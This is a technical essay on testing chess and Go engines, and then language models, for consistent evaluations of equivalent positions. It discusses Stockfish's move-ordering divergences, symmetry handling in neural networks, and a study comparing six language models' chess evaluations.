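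Martin and colleagues also claim that every position has a depth beyond which violations no longer occur. They checked 200 real-game positions with no depth limit and 15 minutes of search. This is weak evidence for such a general claim, because a pair that passes at the last depth reached will appear to have settled even if it would fail one ply deeper. The pair from Carlsen's game passes at every depth from 12 to 19, then fails at 20, 22 and 24, so a tester who stopped at 19 would have concluded that the evaluations had settled. Even if all 200 pairs passed at their final depth, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at that point would be 3/200, or 1.5%.

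### How move order changes an evaluation

The proposed cause begins with how Stockfish lists its legal moves. Like many chess programs, it stores the positions of the pieces in 64-bit numbers called bitboards, with one bit for each square. It finds the pieces by scanning the bits in a fixed order, from a1 to h1, then a2 to h2, and so on up to h8.

Suppose White has knights on b1 and f1. The scan finds the b1 knight first, so its moves come first in the list. The left-right mirror sends b1 to g1 and f1 to c1. The scan now finds the c1 knight first, the counterpart of the one on f1, so the two knights' moves appear in the opposite order. A colour swap has the same effect on pieces that stand on different ranks. White knights on c3 and d5 become black knights on c6 and d4, and the scan reaches d4 first.

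Stockfish sorts moves before searching them, but it has little information to sort by at the start of a search. Moves with equal scores can then stay in the order the program generated them, which differs between the two boards.

The order in which plain alpha-beta search to a fixed depth examines moves affects which lines it skips, but not the value it returns. Suppose White has two moves, A worth +0.30 and B worth +0.50. If the search starts with A, it then examines B and returns +0.50. If it starts with B, it can drop A as soon as one of Black's replies shows that A is worth no more than +0.50, and it again returns +0.50. This pruning alone therefore does not explain the divergences.

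The order matters because Stockfish also takes shortcuts that are not guaranteed to preserve the value. Fluri and colleagues note that it uses principal variation search, a form of alpha-beta search that relies on good move ordering. The search examines the first move fully. For each later move, it first checks only whether the move is better than the best one so far, which takes less work than calculating an exact value. Stockfish often runs this check at a reduced depth for moves late in the list. If a move passes the check, Stockfish searches it again more thoroughly, and otherwise it goes on to the next move.

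Suppose Stockfish has 10 plies left to search in a position, and the best move so far is worth +0.30. Another move sacrifices a knight and wins a queen on the ninth ply. If this move is third in the list on one board, Stockfish might search it to the full 10 plies and find the win. If it is fifteenth on the other board, Stockfish might search it to only 7 plies. That search finds the loss of the knight but not the win of the queen, so Stockfish doesn't search the move again. The two boards receive very different evaluations, although the program follows the same instructions on both.

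These invented numbers also show why a divergence can disappear at a greater depth. With 13 plies left and the same reduction, the search would look 10 plies ahead and find the win wherever the move stood in the list. But it might also begin to find a longer combination on only one of the boards, which could create a new divergence.

Small differences can also grow, because the results of early searches affect how Stockfish sorts moves later. The Chessprogramming wiki compares this to the butterfly effect in chaos theory.

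Martin and colleagues write that Stockfish selects positions by balancing exploration and exploitation, which fits Leela's Monte Carlo tree search better than Stockfish's alpha-beta search. This loose description does not affect their experiment, which changed the move order directly.

Chess programmers already knew about this effect. Years before either study, tissatussa asked the TalkChess forum why Stockfish gave different evaluations after a colour swap, in a thread titled *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, replied that flipping the board changes the order in which a program generates moves, and therefore how deeply it searches each one. Another contributor evaluated four equivalent versions of the position with Stockfish's `eval` command, which applies the scoring function without a search. From White's side, two scored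 +0.35 and two scored -0.35, as they should have, so the difference had come from the search.

Move order can even make a program lose a game. A contributor to *Position flipping* had written a program for giveaway chess, where players try to lose all their pieces. Its opening book contained lines ending in positions it could solve in fewer than 10 million nodes. In one game, it reached the colour swap of a position from the book. The search broke ties by move order, and this time it used 50 million nodes and ran out of memory. The program then played a random move and lost. The programmer fixed this by making the program treat every position as if it were playing White.

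### The sorting experiment

To test whether move order was responsible, Martin and colleagues modified Stockfish's move generator. One version sorted the moves on the original board by the numbers that encode them. A second version put the corresponding moves on the transformed board in the same order. For example, if c3 to c4 came first on the original board, f3 to f4 came first on its left-right mirror image.

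They counted a difference as explained by move order if the two evaluations differed before the change and were exactly equal after it. The table shows the share of differences explained this way. The Lichess positions in this experiment had no castling rights.

| Positions | Depth | Colour swap | Left-right mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 10.0% | 9.68% |
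| Lichess | 10 | 64.45% | 67.76% |
| Lichess | 20 | 4.94% | 5.37% |

The results at depth 10 are strong evidence because evaluations can take many values, so more than 90% of the differences on random positions would be very unlikely to become exactly zero by chance. They also suggest that Stockfish's scoring function gave the two boards the same scores in these searches, since different scores would usually have left some difference between the evaluations.

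At depth 20, at least 90% of the differences on random positions and about 95% of those on Lichess positions remain after sorting the moves. This may be partly because exact equality is a strict requirement for a larger search, where any other small asymmetry can change a choice somewhere in the tree and leave a difference of a few centipawns.

Martin and colleagues therefore also tried a looser criterion, which counted a difference as explained if it was less than 0.4 pawns after sorting. This raised the share at depth 20 to about 50% for both sets of positions. But they do not say whether they included pairs that already differed by less than 0.4 before sorting. At least half of the Lichess colour swaps did, since their median difference was 0.06. If the 50% includes such pairs, it is a poor measure of the effect of sorting.

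The looser criterion also needs a control. A small change can have large effects in a deep search, so any new move order might remove some large differences by chance. A tester could measure this by shuffling the moves independently on the two boards and counting how many large differences disappear. If matching the order removed many more than shuffling did, this would show that the mismatch had caused them. Martin and colleagues report no such comparison.

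Another possible cause is the transposition table, which stores search results. The program computes a number from each position, called its hash key, which determines where in the table the result goes. Two positions may be assigned the same place, and one result then overwrites the other. Equivalent positions normally have different hash keys, so different results get overwritten on the two boards. The search may therefore find a stored result on one board that has been lost on the other.

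In *Position flipping*, one programmer proposed checking a program by running the same search on a position and its colour swap, which should give identical results. Another replied that this would work only with the hash table switched off. The first agreed, and suggested using a second set of hash codes that would give both positions the same key.

This could explain why sorting worked so much better at depth 10. A shallow search stores fewer results, so fewer of them compete for space. Martin and colleagues do not report testing this explanation. Repeating their experiment at depth 20 with matching hash keys would show how much of the remainder comes from the table.

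The researchers' explanation for some small irregularities in the results is less convincing. They suggest that some transformed positions may not be equivalent to the originals, for instance because pawns end up farther from promotion. But both transformations keep every pawn's distance from promotion the same, so if pawns did end up farther away, the researchers' code contained a mistake.

### Mates found on only one board

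Stockfish found mate on only one of the two boards in 0.4% of Lichess pairs at depth 20. Such mates also occurred in random pairs, where they inflated the mean. Using the same move order reduced the difference to less than 0.4 pawns in about 45% of the affected random pairs and 60% of the affected Lichess pairs. That left about 2% of all random pairs and 0.2% of all Lichess pairs, which Martin and colleagues say they cannot explain.

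Martin and colleagues looked at a sample of the unexplained pairs and found that the evaluations tended to be very high. The difference between a pair's evaluations is harmless if both show the same side winning easily, but not if one is close to zero. They don't report how many pairs were of each kind, which they could have found out by converting the evaluations to expected scores.

Fluri and colleagues' results suggest that some large differences are not harmless. They found that when Stockfish used its neural network, expected scores diverged by more than 0.75 in 0.2% of colour swaps, or about 800 of the 400,000 middle-game positions. Two evaluations that both indicate an easy win for the same player cannot diverge this much.

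### Bug or feature?

Martin and colleagues call the effect "a feature, not a bug". They argue that the order of moves is arbitrary when the search has no information to guide it, so neither order is more correct. They could have patched Stockfish to use matching orders, but this would have slowed the program without making it play better.

That argument is convincing for most of the differences at depth 10. At depth 20, it is a reasonable hypothesis, but their experiment does not confirm it. Mathieu Acher, one of the four researchers, was more cautious in a post titled *Metamorphic Testing, Reproducibility, and a Curious Chess Engine Mystery*, where he called move ordering "one of the reasons" for the violations. He also wrote that many of the discrepancies at depth 10 were debatable, but that the evaluations of +0.66 and -2.17 in the pair from Carlsen's game stood out.

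That pair also conflicts with the statement in the paper's conclusion that the researchers found no realistic positions with discrepancies at large depths. The source position comes from a real game, and the search went to depth 20. The searches that found a mate in only one of two equivalent Lichess positions also went to depth 20. The statement can be correct only if "large" means deeper than 20.

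Martin and colleagues looked for the Stockfish developers' reaction to the original study and found only a short GitHub discussion, number 4610, which led to no detailed exchange and no changes to the program. The conclusion that the effect is a feature is therefore the researchers' own, and no official response from the developers confirms it.

The project's usual procedure suggests how the developers would treat a patch. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, proposed changes go through statistical tests that use games at short and long time controls to measure whether a change affects results. A patch that made evaluations more consistent but slowed the search could easily fail, even if people who use Stockfish for analysis would have welcomed it.

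Move order causes many divergences, but a particular divergence can still come from a bug. A developer of the chess program Komodo described one such bug in the same thread as Hyatt's explanation. Komodo's scoring function checked whether a rook or queen attacked along a file through a pawn, but it checked only one piece. In one position, the pawn had a queen directly behind it, then a bishop, then a rook. If the scan found the rook first, the function treated the bishop as blocking the attack and never checked the queen. On the flipped board, the scan found the queen first and counted the attack. The developer fixed the bug, but noted that such fixes rarely add much playing strength.

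The scan order caused this divergence too, but here the program was wrong, because the queen attacked through the pawn on both boards. A test of the scoring function alone can catch such mistakes, since no search is involved. Crafty has such a test built in. According to a comment in Debian's copy of *evtest.c*, a Crafty source file, the program scores the mirrored and colour-swapped versions of a position, and all the scores must be identical except for sign.

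A tester can therefore compare the scoring function's results first and treat any difference as a mistake, unless the developers knowingly accepted it to save time. If the scores match, the divergence comes from the search and is harder to interpret. The Chessprogramming wiki suggests investigating when a deterministic program needs vastly more time or depth to solve a tactical position than to solve the same position with the colours swapped.

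The distinction between a bug and a feature matters more to developers than to users. A player who analyses the position from Carlsen's game at depth 20 gets an evaluation that White is either slightly better or winning, depending on which equivalent version of the board they use.

### Neural and handcrafted evaluation

Fluri and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1, which could still use either a neural network or the older handcrafted formula to evaluate positions. They matched each version to Leela's playing strength over at least 1,000 games. The handcrafted version needed about 4.1 million nodes, some 50 times as many as the neural version's 81,000. A later passage in the paper gives 1.4 million, so the ratio is uncertain.

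They then reran the handcrafted version with only 81,000 nodes to separate the effect of the scoring function from that of searching more. The table shows how often expected scores differed by more than 0.05 and, after the slash, by more than 0.5.

| Test | Neural, 81,000 nodes | Handcrafted, equal strength | Handcrafted, 81,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 25.6% / 1.1% | 17.0% / 0.2% | 23.2% / 1.2% |
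| Colour swap | 25.0% / 0.9% | 16.4% / 0.2% | 25.8% / 1.0% |
| Forced moves | 11.1% / 0.8% | 15.6% / 0.4% | 25.0% / 1.9% |
| Rotations and reflections | 7.5% / 1.8% | 3.7% / 0.4% | 25.9% / 6.9% |

At equal playing strength, the handcrafted version was more consistent than the neural network version in most of the tests. The main exception was that it had more small divergences after forced moves. At equal node counts, its overall advantage disappeared. The two versions had almost the same colour-swap rates, and the handcrafted version did much worse on forced moves and on rotations and reflections. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the scoring function.

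For colour swaps, replacing the scoring function at 81,000 nodes barely changed the divergence rate, while extra search lowered the handcrafted version's rate from 25.8% to 16.4%. This would be expected if most of these divergences came from the search. For rotations and reflections, the scoring function mattered a great deal. The handcrafted version's rate at 81,000 nodes was more than three times the neural version's.

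Even for colour swaps, extra search mainly removed the large divergences. The rate of divergences above 0.05 fell by about a third, while the rate above 0.5 fell by four fifths. Martin and colleagues likewise found that most of the violations left at depth 20 in real games were small.

Recommended and forced moves may diverge for another reason. In *Regression analysis of the eval-result relationship* on GitHub, a Stockfish user compared evaluations with game results on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluation of +200 centipawns corresponded to an average result of 0.80. If the program treated both sides alike, -200 should have corresponded to 0.20, but it corresponded to 0.13.

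The user attributed the gap to a term in the evaluation called optimism, and pointed out that it makes the evaluation jump after a move even when the position is no better or worse. If version 15.1 behaved the same way, optimism would add to the divergences after recommended and forced moves, because the second position has the other player to move. It would not affect colour swaps, in which the player to move has the same prospects on both boards.

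### Why Stockfish's rates cannot be compared with Leela's

Leela's expected scores diverged by more than 0.05 on only 0.4% of the same colour swaps, compared with 25.0% for the neural version of Stockfish. This roughly 60-fold difference doesn't measure how much less consistent Stockfish is, because its scores are spread further apart. As explained earlier, it gives expected scores of 1 and -1 much more readily than Leela. Suppose each program rates a position as slightly better on one board and nearly winning on the other. Leela might give 0.20 and 0.50, while Stockfish gives 0.15 and 0.90. The divergence is 0.30 for Leela and 0.75 for Stockfish, although the underlying disagreement is the same.

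Fluri and colleagues suggest that the many extreme divergences are also evidence that Stockfish's conversion from centipawns to winning probabilities is not well calibrated. If a position really offered a near-certain win, an equivalent position could not be roughly level.

Ranking the tests within each program is more informative, because it does not require the two programs' scales to match. Colour swaps produced the lowest rate of divergences above 0.05 in Leela, but the second-highest in Stockfish with its neural network. Leela's input conversion largely undoes the swap, whereas Stockfish generates moves on the board as it stands, so the swap changes the order in which it generates them.

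## Networks with symmetry built in

Developers can also use equivalent positions while building a program. They can train its network on transformed copies of each position, combine the network's outputs for several orientations, convert every position to one standard orientation, or tie the network's weights together so that its outputs must agree. Go offers the most scope for this because all eight symmetries of the board are valid in every position. Some of these methods guarantee that the network passes a symmetry test, so a tester needs to know which ones a program uses before interpreting a low divergence rate.

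### Training on transformed copies

The training data for a network like Leela's pairs each position with two targets, the move probabilities from the search and the result of the game. Data augmentation adds rotated and reflected copies. The developer has to transform the move probabilities along with the board, but the result stays the same. If the search gave the highest probability to a move on the third line from the left, the mirrored copy must give it to the matching move on the third line from the right.

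*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself, learned from all eight versions of each position. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes another copy that developers can make in Go by swapping the black and white stones and reversing the recorded result. The reversed result can be wrong if komi stays with White. In the earlier example, White won by 2.5 points before the swap and by 12.5 after it, so reversing the result would teach the network that Black had won.

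Storing all eight copies takes eight times as much memory. A developer can avoid this by picking one orientation at random each time training uses a position. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) instead proposes generating all the copies but keeping only the one for which the value network's estimate is least certain. The aim was to improve AlphaZero's poor value estimates for positions that its search had skipped during training.

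Augmentation doesn't guarantee consistency. The network has the same target for all eight orientations, but the errors that remain after training can differ between orientations. A symmetry test on such a network therefore still measures how well it has learned the symmetry.

### Averaging and random orientation

The second method changes how the program uses a network after training. For full averaging, the program runs the network on all eight transformed versions of the position. It then maps each set of move probabilities back to the original orientation and averages the eight sets of probabilities and the eight values. This takes eight network evaluations instead of one.

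Suppose a network gives a Go position an expected score of 0.5 in four of its eight orientations and 0.1 in the other four. The largest divergence is then 0.4. If the program averages the network's scores over all eight orientations, it uses the same eight inputs whichever orientation it starts from, so it always returns 0.3 and the divergence is zero.

Averaging also makes the evaluation more accurate, as long as accuracy means the average squared error over the eight orientations. If the correct expected score is t, that error before averaging is

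(0.3 - t)² + 0.04,

where 0.04 is the variance of the eight scores. Averaging removes the 0.04 and leaves the rest. If t is 0.3, no error remains. If t is 0.9, the squared error only falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and a symmetry test on the averaged program can't detect any of it. A tester who can switch averaging off should do so, because the differences between the eight separate scores are the only information that this test can provide about the network.

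AlphaGo Zero used a method that takes less computation. Whenever its search reached a new position, it picked one of the eight orientations at random and evaluated only that one. This requires no extra network evaluations, and as Silver and colleagues explain, the search then averages over the different biases of the orientations. In the example, each evaluation would return 0.5 or 0.1 with equal probability, a standard deviation of 0.2. If the search averaged 400 such evaluations of the same set of positions, the standard deviation of the result would be about 0.2 / √400 = 0.01. However, the move probabilities also vary with the orientation, so two searches may not examine the same positions.

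KataGo also evaluates positions in random orientations by default, through a setting called `nnRandomize`, according to a 2024 copy of *gtp_example.cfg*, its example configuration file for play and analysis. Another setting, `rootNumSymmetriesToSample`, controls how many orientations KataGo averages at the root of the search. The default is one, so there is no averaging. Raising it to eight would give equivalent root positions the same initial evaluation, but KataGo would still evaluate deeper positions in random orientations.

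In a symmetry test, random orientation has the same effect as any other randomness in a program's answers. In the example, single evaluations of two equivalent positions would differ half the time, but so would two evaluations of the same position, so the baseline from repeated inputs would account for the entire divergence rate. KataGo caches network outputs and may return a stored one when the tester repeats a position, which would make the baseline look smaller than it is. Restarting the program between evaluations avoids this. To measure how well the network itself has learned the symmetry, the tester should turn `nnRandomize` off.

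### Why AlphaZero stopped using the eight symmetries

DeepMind built AlphaZero to extend AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to chess and shogi. Silver and colleagues dropped the transformed training copies and the random orientations because the rules of chess and shogi are not the same in every direction. They could have kept these methods for Go, but they wanted one algorithm for all three games.

AlphaZero was strong at Go without using the board's symmetries. It beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. This is two standard deviations from an even score, which is moderate evidence that AlphaZero was the stronger player. It does not show that the symmetries were useless to AlphaGo Zero, because the two programs also trained differently. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best network so far, and replaced that network only when a new one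 beat it by a sufficient margin, while AlphaZero continually updated a single network. AlphaZero's opponent was also not the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, which had a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days.

The match therefore shows that a program can become very strong at Go without using the board's symmetries, but not how much faster AlphaZero would have learned by using them. It also provides no information about consistency, because Silver and colleagues compared the programs by their results.

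### One standard orientation

In the third method, the program converts all equivalent versions of a position to the same one before running the network. It might generate all eight versions of a Go board, write each as a string of symbols, and choose the one that comes first alphabetically. After the evaluation, it maps the move probabilities back to the original orientation. Choosing the version takes some computation, but the program needs only one network evaluation. A drawback is that a single new stone can change which version comes first, so the network may receive consecutive positions from a game in different orientations.

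A simpler rule uses the location of one piece, but it needs a way to handle ties. Pikafish, a Chinese chess program, mirrors the board when the king is on the f-file, which moves the king to the d-file. Mirroring leaves a king on the middle of the nine files where it is, so the rule does not determine which version to use. In *NNUE Weight Symmetry*, a user answering a question from Klamath233 explained that Pikafish's network treats mirror images differently only in this case. A symmetry test of the network is therefore informative only for positions with the king on the middle file.

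AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both represent every board from the side of the player to move, which is standard orientation applied to the colours. In Go, the network also needs an input for that player's colour, because White receives komi. AlphaGo Zero had no separate input for komi, so a tester could not give komi to Black instead. A valid colour-swap test was therefore impossible for that network, even though its encoding of the stones was the same for both colours.

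The method works only if both players have the same pieces and aims. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) trained a program for a historical game in which 16 attackers face a king and eight defenders, so swapping colours never produces an equivalent position. They gave each player separate policy and value outputs because a single set would have had to learn two different evaluation functions.

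### Input formats in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero's classic format standardises the colours but not left and right, which probably explains its low colour-swap rate. The source code of lczerolens, a separate Python library that reproduces this format, reverses the order of the ranks only when Black is to move.

The program has also supported a more thorough format since 2020. The release notes for version 0.25.0-rc1, which a contributor posted in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960*, list three training data formats. The first is the existing standard, and the second can record castling in Chess960, a variant in which the back-rank pieces start in a shuffled order. The third extends the second so that trivially equivalent positions no longer have different network inputs.

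The notes do not list the transformations this last format covers. Under the rules of chess, it could mirror any position without castling rights, and use all eight symmetries if there were also no pawns. A network trained with such a format would pass the rotation and reflection tests on pawnless boards almost automatically. The network that Fluri and colleagues tested often failed them, so it probably did not use such a format. Anyone who repeats the test with a newer network should first check its input format, because a much lower failure rate might come from the format rather than from better training.

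### How Stockfish's network handles the two sides

Stockfish's network has two views of the board, one for White and one for Black. The program stores intermediate sums for each view in an accumulator and, to save time, updates only the parts that a move changes. According to a contributor to *NNUE Question* (2020), a thread on the TalkChess forum, the program orders the two sets of sums by side to move only when it passes them to the next layer. This gives the network the mover's perspective without recalculating everything.

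Stockfish took this design from shogi programs, and its first network in 2020 kept a feature that suits shogi better than chess. It produced Black's view by rotating the board 180° instead of reflecting the ranks. Chess programs commonly number the squares from 0 to 63, starting with a1. With this numbering, applying `xor 56` to a square's number reflects the ranks, and `xor 63` rotates the board. For example, e1 is number 4, so `xor 56` gives 60 (e8), while `xor 63` gives 59 (d8). According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the rotation looks strange for chess, and its effect on playing strength was unclear. Correcting it would have meant changing both the training and the program, and would probably have made some existing training runs useless.

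Because of the rotation, a colour-swap test measured whether the network had learned that left-right mirror images are equivalent. Suppose White is to move with a king on e1. In the swapped position, Black is to move with a king on e8, which the rotation moves to d1. The network therefore received the mirror image of its original input. Swapping the colours and also rotating the position by 180° would have given it identical inputs.

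Another contributor to *NNUE Question* pointed out that a program could remove the difference between rotating and reflecting by always mirroring the board so that the king stands on the a- to d-files. This would also halve the number of weights in the input layer. But when the king crosses to the other half of the board, every piece changes places in that view, so the program has to rebuild the accumulator. In *Devlog of Leorik*, a thread about another chess program, one contributor suggested maintaining a second, mirrored accumulator instead, which would speed up king moves but probably slow the program down overall.

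Stockfish's later networks probably treat mirror-image positions alike. When Martin and colleagues searched such positions to a depth of 10, matching the move order removed most of the differences between the results.

With standard orientation, a symmetry test checks the conversion code rather than what the network has learned. The test is still worth running because a mistake in the code could affect every evaluation. The tester can run the network without search and set the threshold at zero, or just above it to allow for rounding.

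### Equivariant networks

A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. If N is the network, g reflects the board and g′ reflects a set of moves, the requirement for the policy is

N(gx) = g′N(x) for every position x.

The value must simply stay the same, which mathematicians call invariance.

Developers can guarantee that a network respects a symmetry by tying its weights, which means using the same number in several places. For example, suppose a board has two squares containing the numbers 3 and 1, and a layer has one output for each square. Each output is 0.2 times the number on its own square plus 0.1 times the number on the other, which gives 0.7 and 0.5. If the inputs are swapped to 1 and 3, the outputs become 0.5 and 0.7. The outputs swap in this way for any two inputs and any two weights, so training cannot break the symmetry.

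*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) applied weight tying to convolutional filters, which are small grids of weights that a network uses at every point of the board. Making a 5 × 5 filter symmetric under all eight transformations reduces its 25 weights to six independent ones. Some filters in the untied network developed symmetric patterns through training alone. But tying every filter this way limits what the network can represent, because a fully symmetric filter gives the same output whether a stone is to the left or right of a point.

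The networks in *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (Carroll and Beel, 2020) avoid this restriction by running each layer on several versions of its input. For a left-right reflection, the network starts with two copies of the board. Each layer runs once on the pair of copies and once on their reflections in the opposite order. The network then reflects the second result back and passes both results to the next layer. If the original board is reflected, the two results swap places and each is reflected. The network adds them at the end, and because the order of addition does not matter, the sum is the reflected output.

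AlphaZero's chess network identifies a move by its starting square and its direction, so the final layer has to reflect both. Reflecting only the square would turn a north-east move from e2 into a north-east move from d2, when it should become a north-west move.

Carroll and Beel tested the method on checkers, using nearly a million positions from 22,000 tournament games. At every size tested, the equivariant networks predicted the next move more accurately than ordinary networks with a similar number of weights, and they were slightly less prone to overfitting. But an equivariant layer performs more operations, and the number of operations rises in proportion to the number of symmetries, so the gain might shrink or disappear if both networks had the same computing time. Better move prediction does not necessarily mean better play, and the experiment included no matches.

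A contributor to *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, a forum thread about the Go program Leela Zero, argued that building symmetry into a network could slow its learning. Networks start training from random weights, and tying weights together leaves fewer independent starting points that might turn out to be useful. With random orientations in self-play, what the network learns in one orientation also spreads to the others through the training games. The contributor offered no experiment to support this argument.

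An equivariant network passes tests of the symmetries it was designed for, apart from rounding errors. As with standard orientation, a larger discrepancy indicates a programming mistake. Tests of other transformations are still informative. Carroll and Beel's checkers network, for example, handles left-right reflection through its weights but relies on a separate conversion to show the board from the mover's side.

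### When the search can still diverge

A consistent network does not always make the whole program consistent. *Equivariant MuZero* (2023) proves that one type of program based on MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, chooses corresponding actions in equivalent situations if all its networks are equivariant.

The same reasoning applies to the search formula from the first section. At the start, corresponding moves on the two boards have equal probabilities, values and visit counts, so the formula gives them equal scores. The search then follows corresponding moves, reaches equivalent positions and receives equal values from the network. The two trees therefore match after every visit, and their final evaluations are equal.

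In practice, the trees can diverge when two moves have equal scores and the program picks the one listed first. Rounding can also make them diverge by reversing the order of two nearly equal scores. Other possible causes are multiple threads, random noise and different position histories. A divergence in a program with an equivariant network and this kind of search therefore points to one of these causes or to a bug.

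Alpha-beta search gives less protection, because Stockfish's shortcuts depend on move order even when the network scores equivalent positions identically. The type of search also matters when the network's scores are only approximately consistent. Silver and colleagues argue that errors tend to cancel when Monte Carlo tree search averages many positions, whereas minimax passes the largest errors up to the root. Suppose ten moves are each worth 0.30, but the network scores one of them at 0.70 in one of the equivalent positions. Minimax returns 0.70 there, while an average over equal numbers of visits returns 0.34. The benefit is smaller in a real search, which visits the overrated move more often.

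A developer can avoid most of these problems by converting the position to a standard orientation before the search starts. Equivalent positions then lead to the same search if the program is deterministic, starts with empty tables and receives equivalent histories. The giveaway chess program did this for colours by treating every position as if it were playing White. Converting once per search takes almost no computing time. For left-right mirroring, however, the standard orientation can change during a game, and the program then can't directly reuse results stored on earlier moves.

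## Language models that evaluate chess positions

A chess program converts a FEN string into a board before it evaluates the position. A language model receives the string itself, split into short pieces of text called tokens, and has to work out where the chess pieces are. If one rank is `r1bqkbnr`, its left-right mirror image is `rnbkqb1r`. The model may receive different tokens for the reversed string, which is much rarer in published games. The model also usually answers without a search program that could correct a poor initial evaluation. A consistency test therefore measures both how well the model reads a position and how well it evaluates it.

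### Six models and five tests

In late 2025, *Beyond Accuracy* collected evaluations from six models, in centipawns from White's side, using 500 pairs of positions for each of five tests. Three tests used the colour swap, the left-right mirror, and a 180° rotation of boards without pawns. A fourth gave the same position once as FEN and once in prose.

The fifth test used two positions one legal move apart, with nearly identical FEN strings but Stockfish evaluations at least 80 centipawns apart. The researchers measured how far the model's evaluation moved between the two positions and how far Stockfish's did, and counted the gap between these two amounts as the error. The two positions are not equivalent, so this is not a test of equivalent positions. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so if Stockfish goes from +50 to -150 and the model goes from +50 to +250, the error is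 zero.

The table gives the mean errors in centipawns. For the first four tests, the error is the divergence. The last column shows how far the models' evaluations were from those of Stockfish 16.1 at a depth of 10 plies.

| Model | Colour swap | Rotation | Mirror | FEN and prose | One move apart | Difference from Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 199 | 627 | 196 | 62 | 318 | 330 |
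| GPT-5.1 | 217 | 2,531 | 181 | 48 | 298 | 362 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 368 | 726 | 95 | 36 | 329 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 254 | 997 | 235 | 121 | 400 | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 777 | 855 | 747 | 261 | 559 | 595 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 1,047 | 517 | 476 | 767 | 736 |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which also answers most of the earlier doubts about its method. The colour swap reflected the ranks, and the calculation allows for the reversed sign. However, 349 of the mirrored pairs and 223 of the rotated pairs are only approximately equivalent, because the original positions had castling rights that the transformed ones lack.

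In one colour-swap pair, Stockfish gave -447 for the original, with Black to move, and +425 for the swapped position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave -450 for both. Confusing White's perspective with that of the player to move would not explain the second answer, because White is to move in the swapped position and both perspectives give the same sign. DeepSeek Chat gave -150 and +150, which is perfectly consistent but much further from Stockfish's evaluation of the original.

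### Why the rotation averages mislead

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, treated GPT-5.1's results as a paradox because the model was highly capable but had 1,544 consistency failures, compared with 552 for DeepSeek Chat. The researchers suggested that GPT-5.1 had memorised standard FEN strings and that its evaluations broke down when a transformation produced unfamiliar strings.

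The revised version drops this conclusion because the rotation averages cover very different numbers of pairs. The prompt included instructions to use values such as 30,000 for a forced mate, and to return no evaluation if a position was illegal or the model was uncertain. A pair counts towards the average only if both evaluations are numbers from −10,000 to 10,000. The next table shows what happened to all 500 rotated pairs.

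| Model | Within 300 centipawns | More than 300 apart | Mate-sized score | One or both missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 32 | 274 | 178 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 352 | 9 | 125 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 45 | 42 | 68 | 345 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 24 | 258 | 210 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 32 | 178 | 272 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 53 | 51 | 9 | 387 |

GPT-5.1's average was calculated from 366 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48, and DeepSeek Chat's from 32. DeepSeek Chat had about one-fifteenth as many large divergences as GPT-5.1, which makes it look more stable, but it also had the fewest consistent pairs of the six models. No model evaluated more than 10.6% of the rotated pairs consistently.

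The limit of 10,000 can also give models different averages for the same mistake. Suppose two models give +300 for a position, but one gives +9,000 for the rotated board and the other gives +30,000. The first model's pair counts as a divergence of 8,700 in its average, while the second model's pair is excluded. Including mate-sized scores would not solve the problem, because a single pair scored at +30,000 and -30,000 would raise an average over 500 pairs by 120 centipawns.

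Probabilities would avoid this distortion. The prompt also asked for White's probability of winning, but none of the paper's metrics uses it.

### Do accuracy and stability come apart?

Without the rotation test, the six models rank in almost the same order by average error over the other four tests as by closeness to Stockfish. Only the top two swap places, with GPT-5.1 first on average error and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on closeness to Stockfish.

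Some of this agreement arises because the test with positions one move apart uses Stockfish as its reference. Leaving that test out as well makes little difference. The averages are then 149 centipawns for GPT-5.1, 152 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 166 for Kimi K2 Turbo, 204 for DeepSeek Chat, 593 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 595 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Ranking the models by the share of all pairs they evaluated consistently changes the order more. Over the same three tests, DeepSeek Chat leads with 82%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 81%, Claude with 78%, Kimi with 70%, Grok with 44% and Gemini with 40%. Kimi's share understates its consistency because rate limits blocked 452 of its 6,000 queries in the whole study.

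Four of the six models are clearly more accurate and more stable than the other two, but the order among the four depends on the measure. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship between accuracy and stability.

The study measured accuracy only on the original position in each equivalent pair. If a model evaluates the originals accurately but gives the transformed positions very different evaluations, it must be inaccurate on the transformed positions. Such a model would appear accurate but unstable because it is less accurate on unfamiliar positions than on familiar ones.

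### No repeated inputs and only one reasoning model

The researchers evaluated each input once, so they had no baseline for random variation. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, but this does not guarantee identical answers. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers still varied at this kind of setting in the forecasting test by Fluri and colleagues.

Comparing evaluations from FEN and prose gives an indirect measure of random variation between calls. Both inputs describe the same position, so differences reflect any such variation as well as the effect of the notation. GPT-5.1's evaluations differed by more than 300 centipawns in only 4 of 491 pairs, and Kimi K2 Turbo's in none of 441. Large random changes must therefore have been rare for these two models, at least on these opening positions. Grok 4.1 Fast's evaluations differed by more than 300 centipawns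 in 124 of 395 pairs, but without repeated calls on the same input, it is impossible to tell how many of these differences came from randomness.

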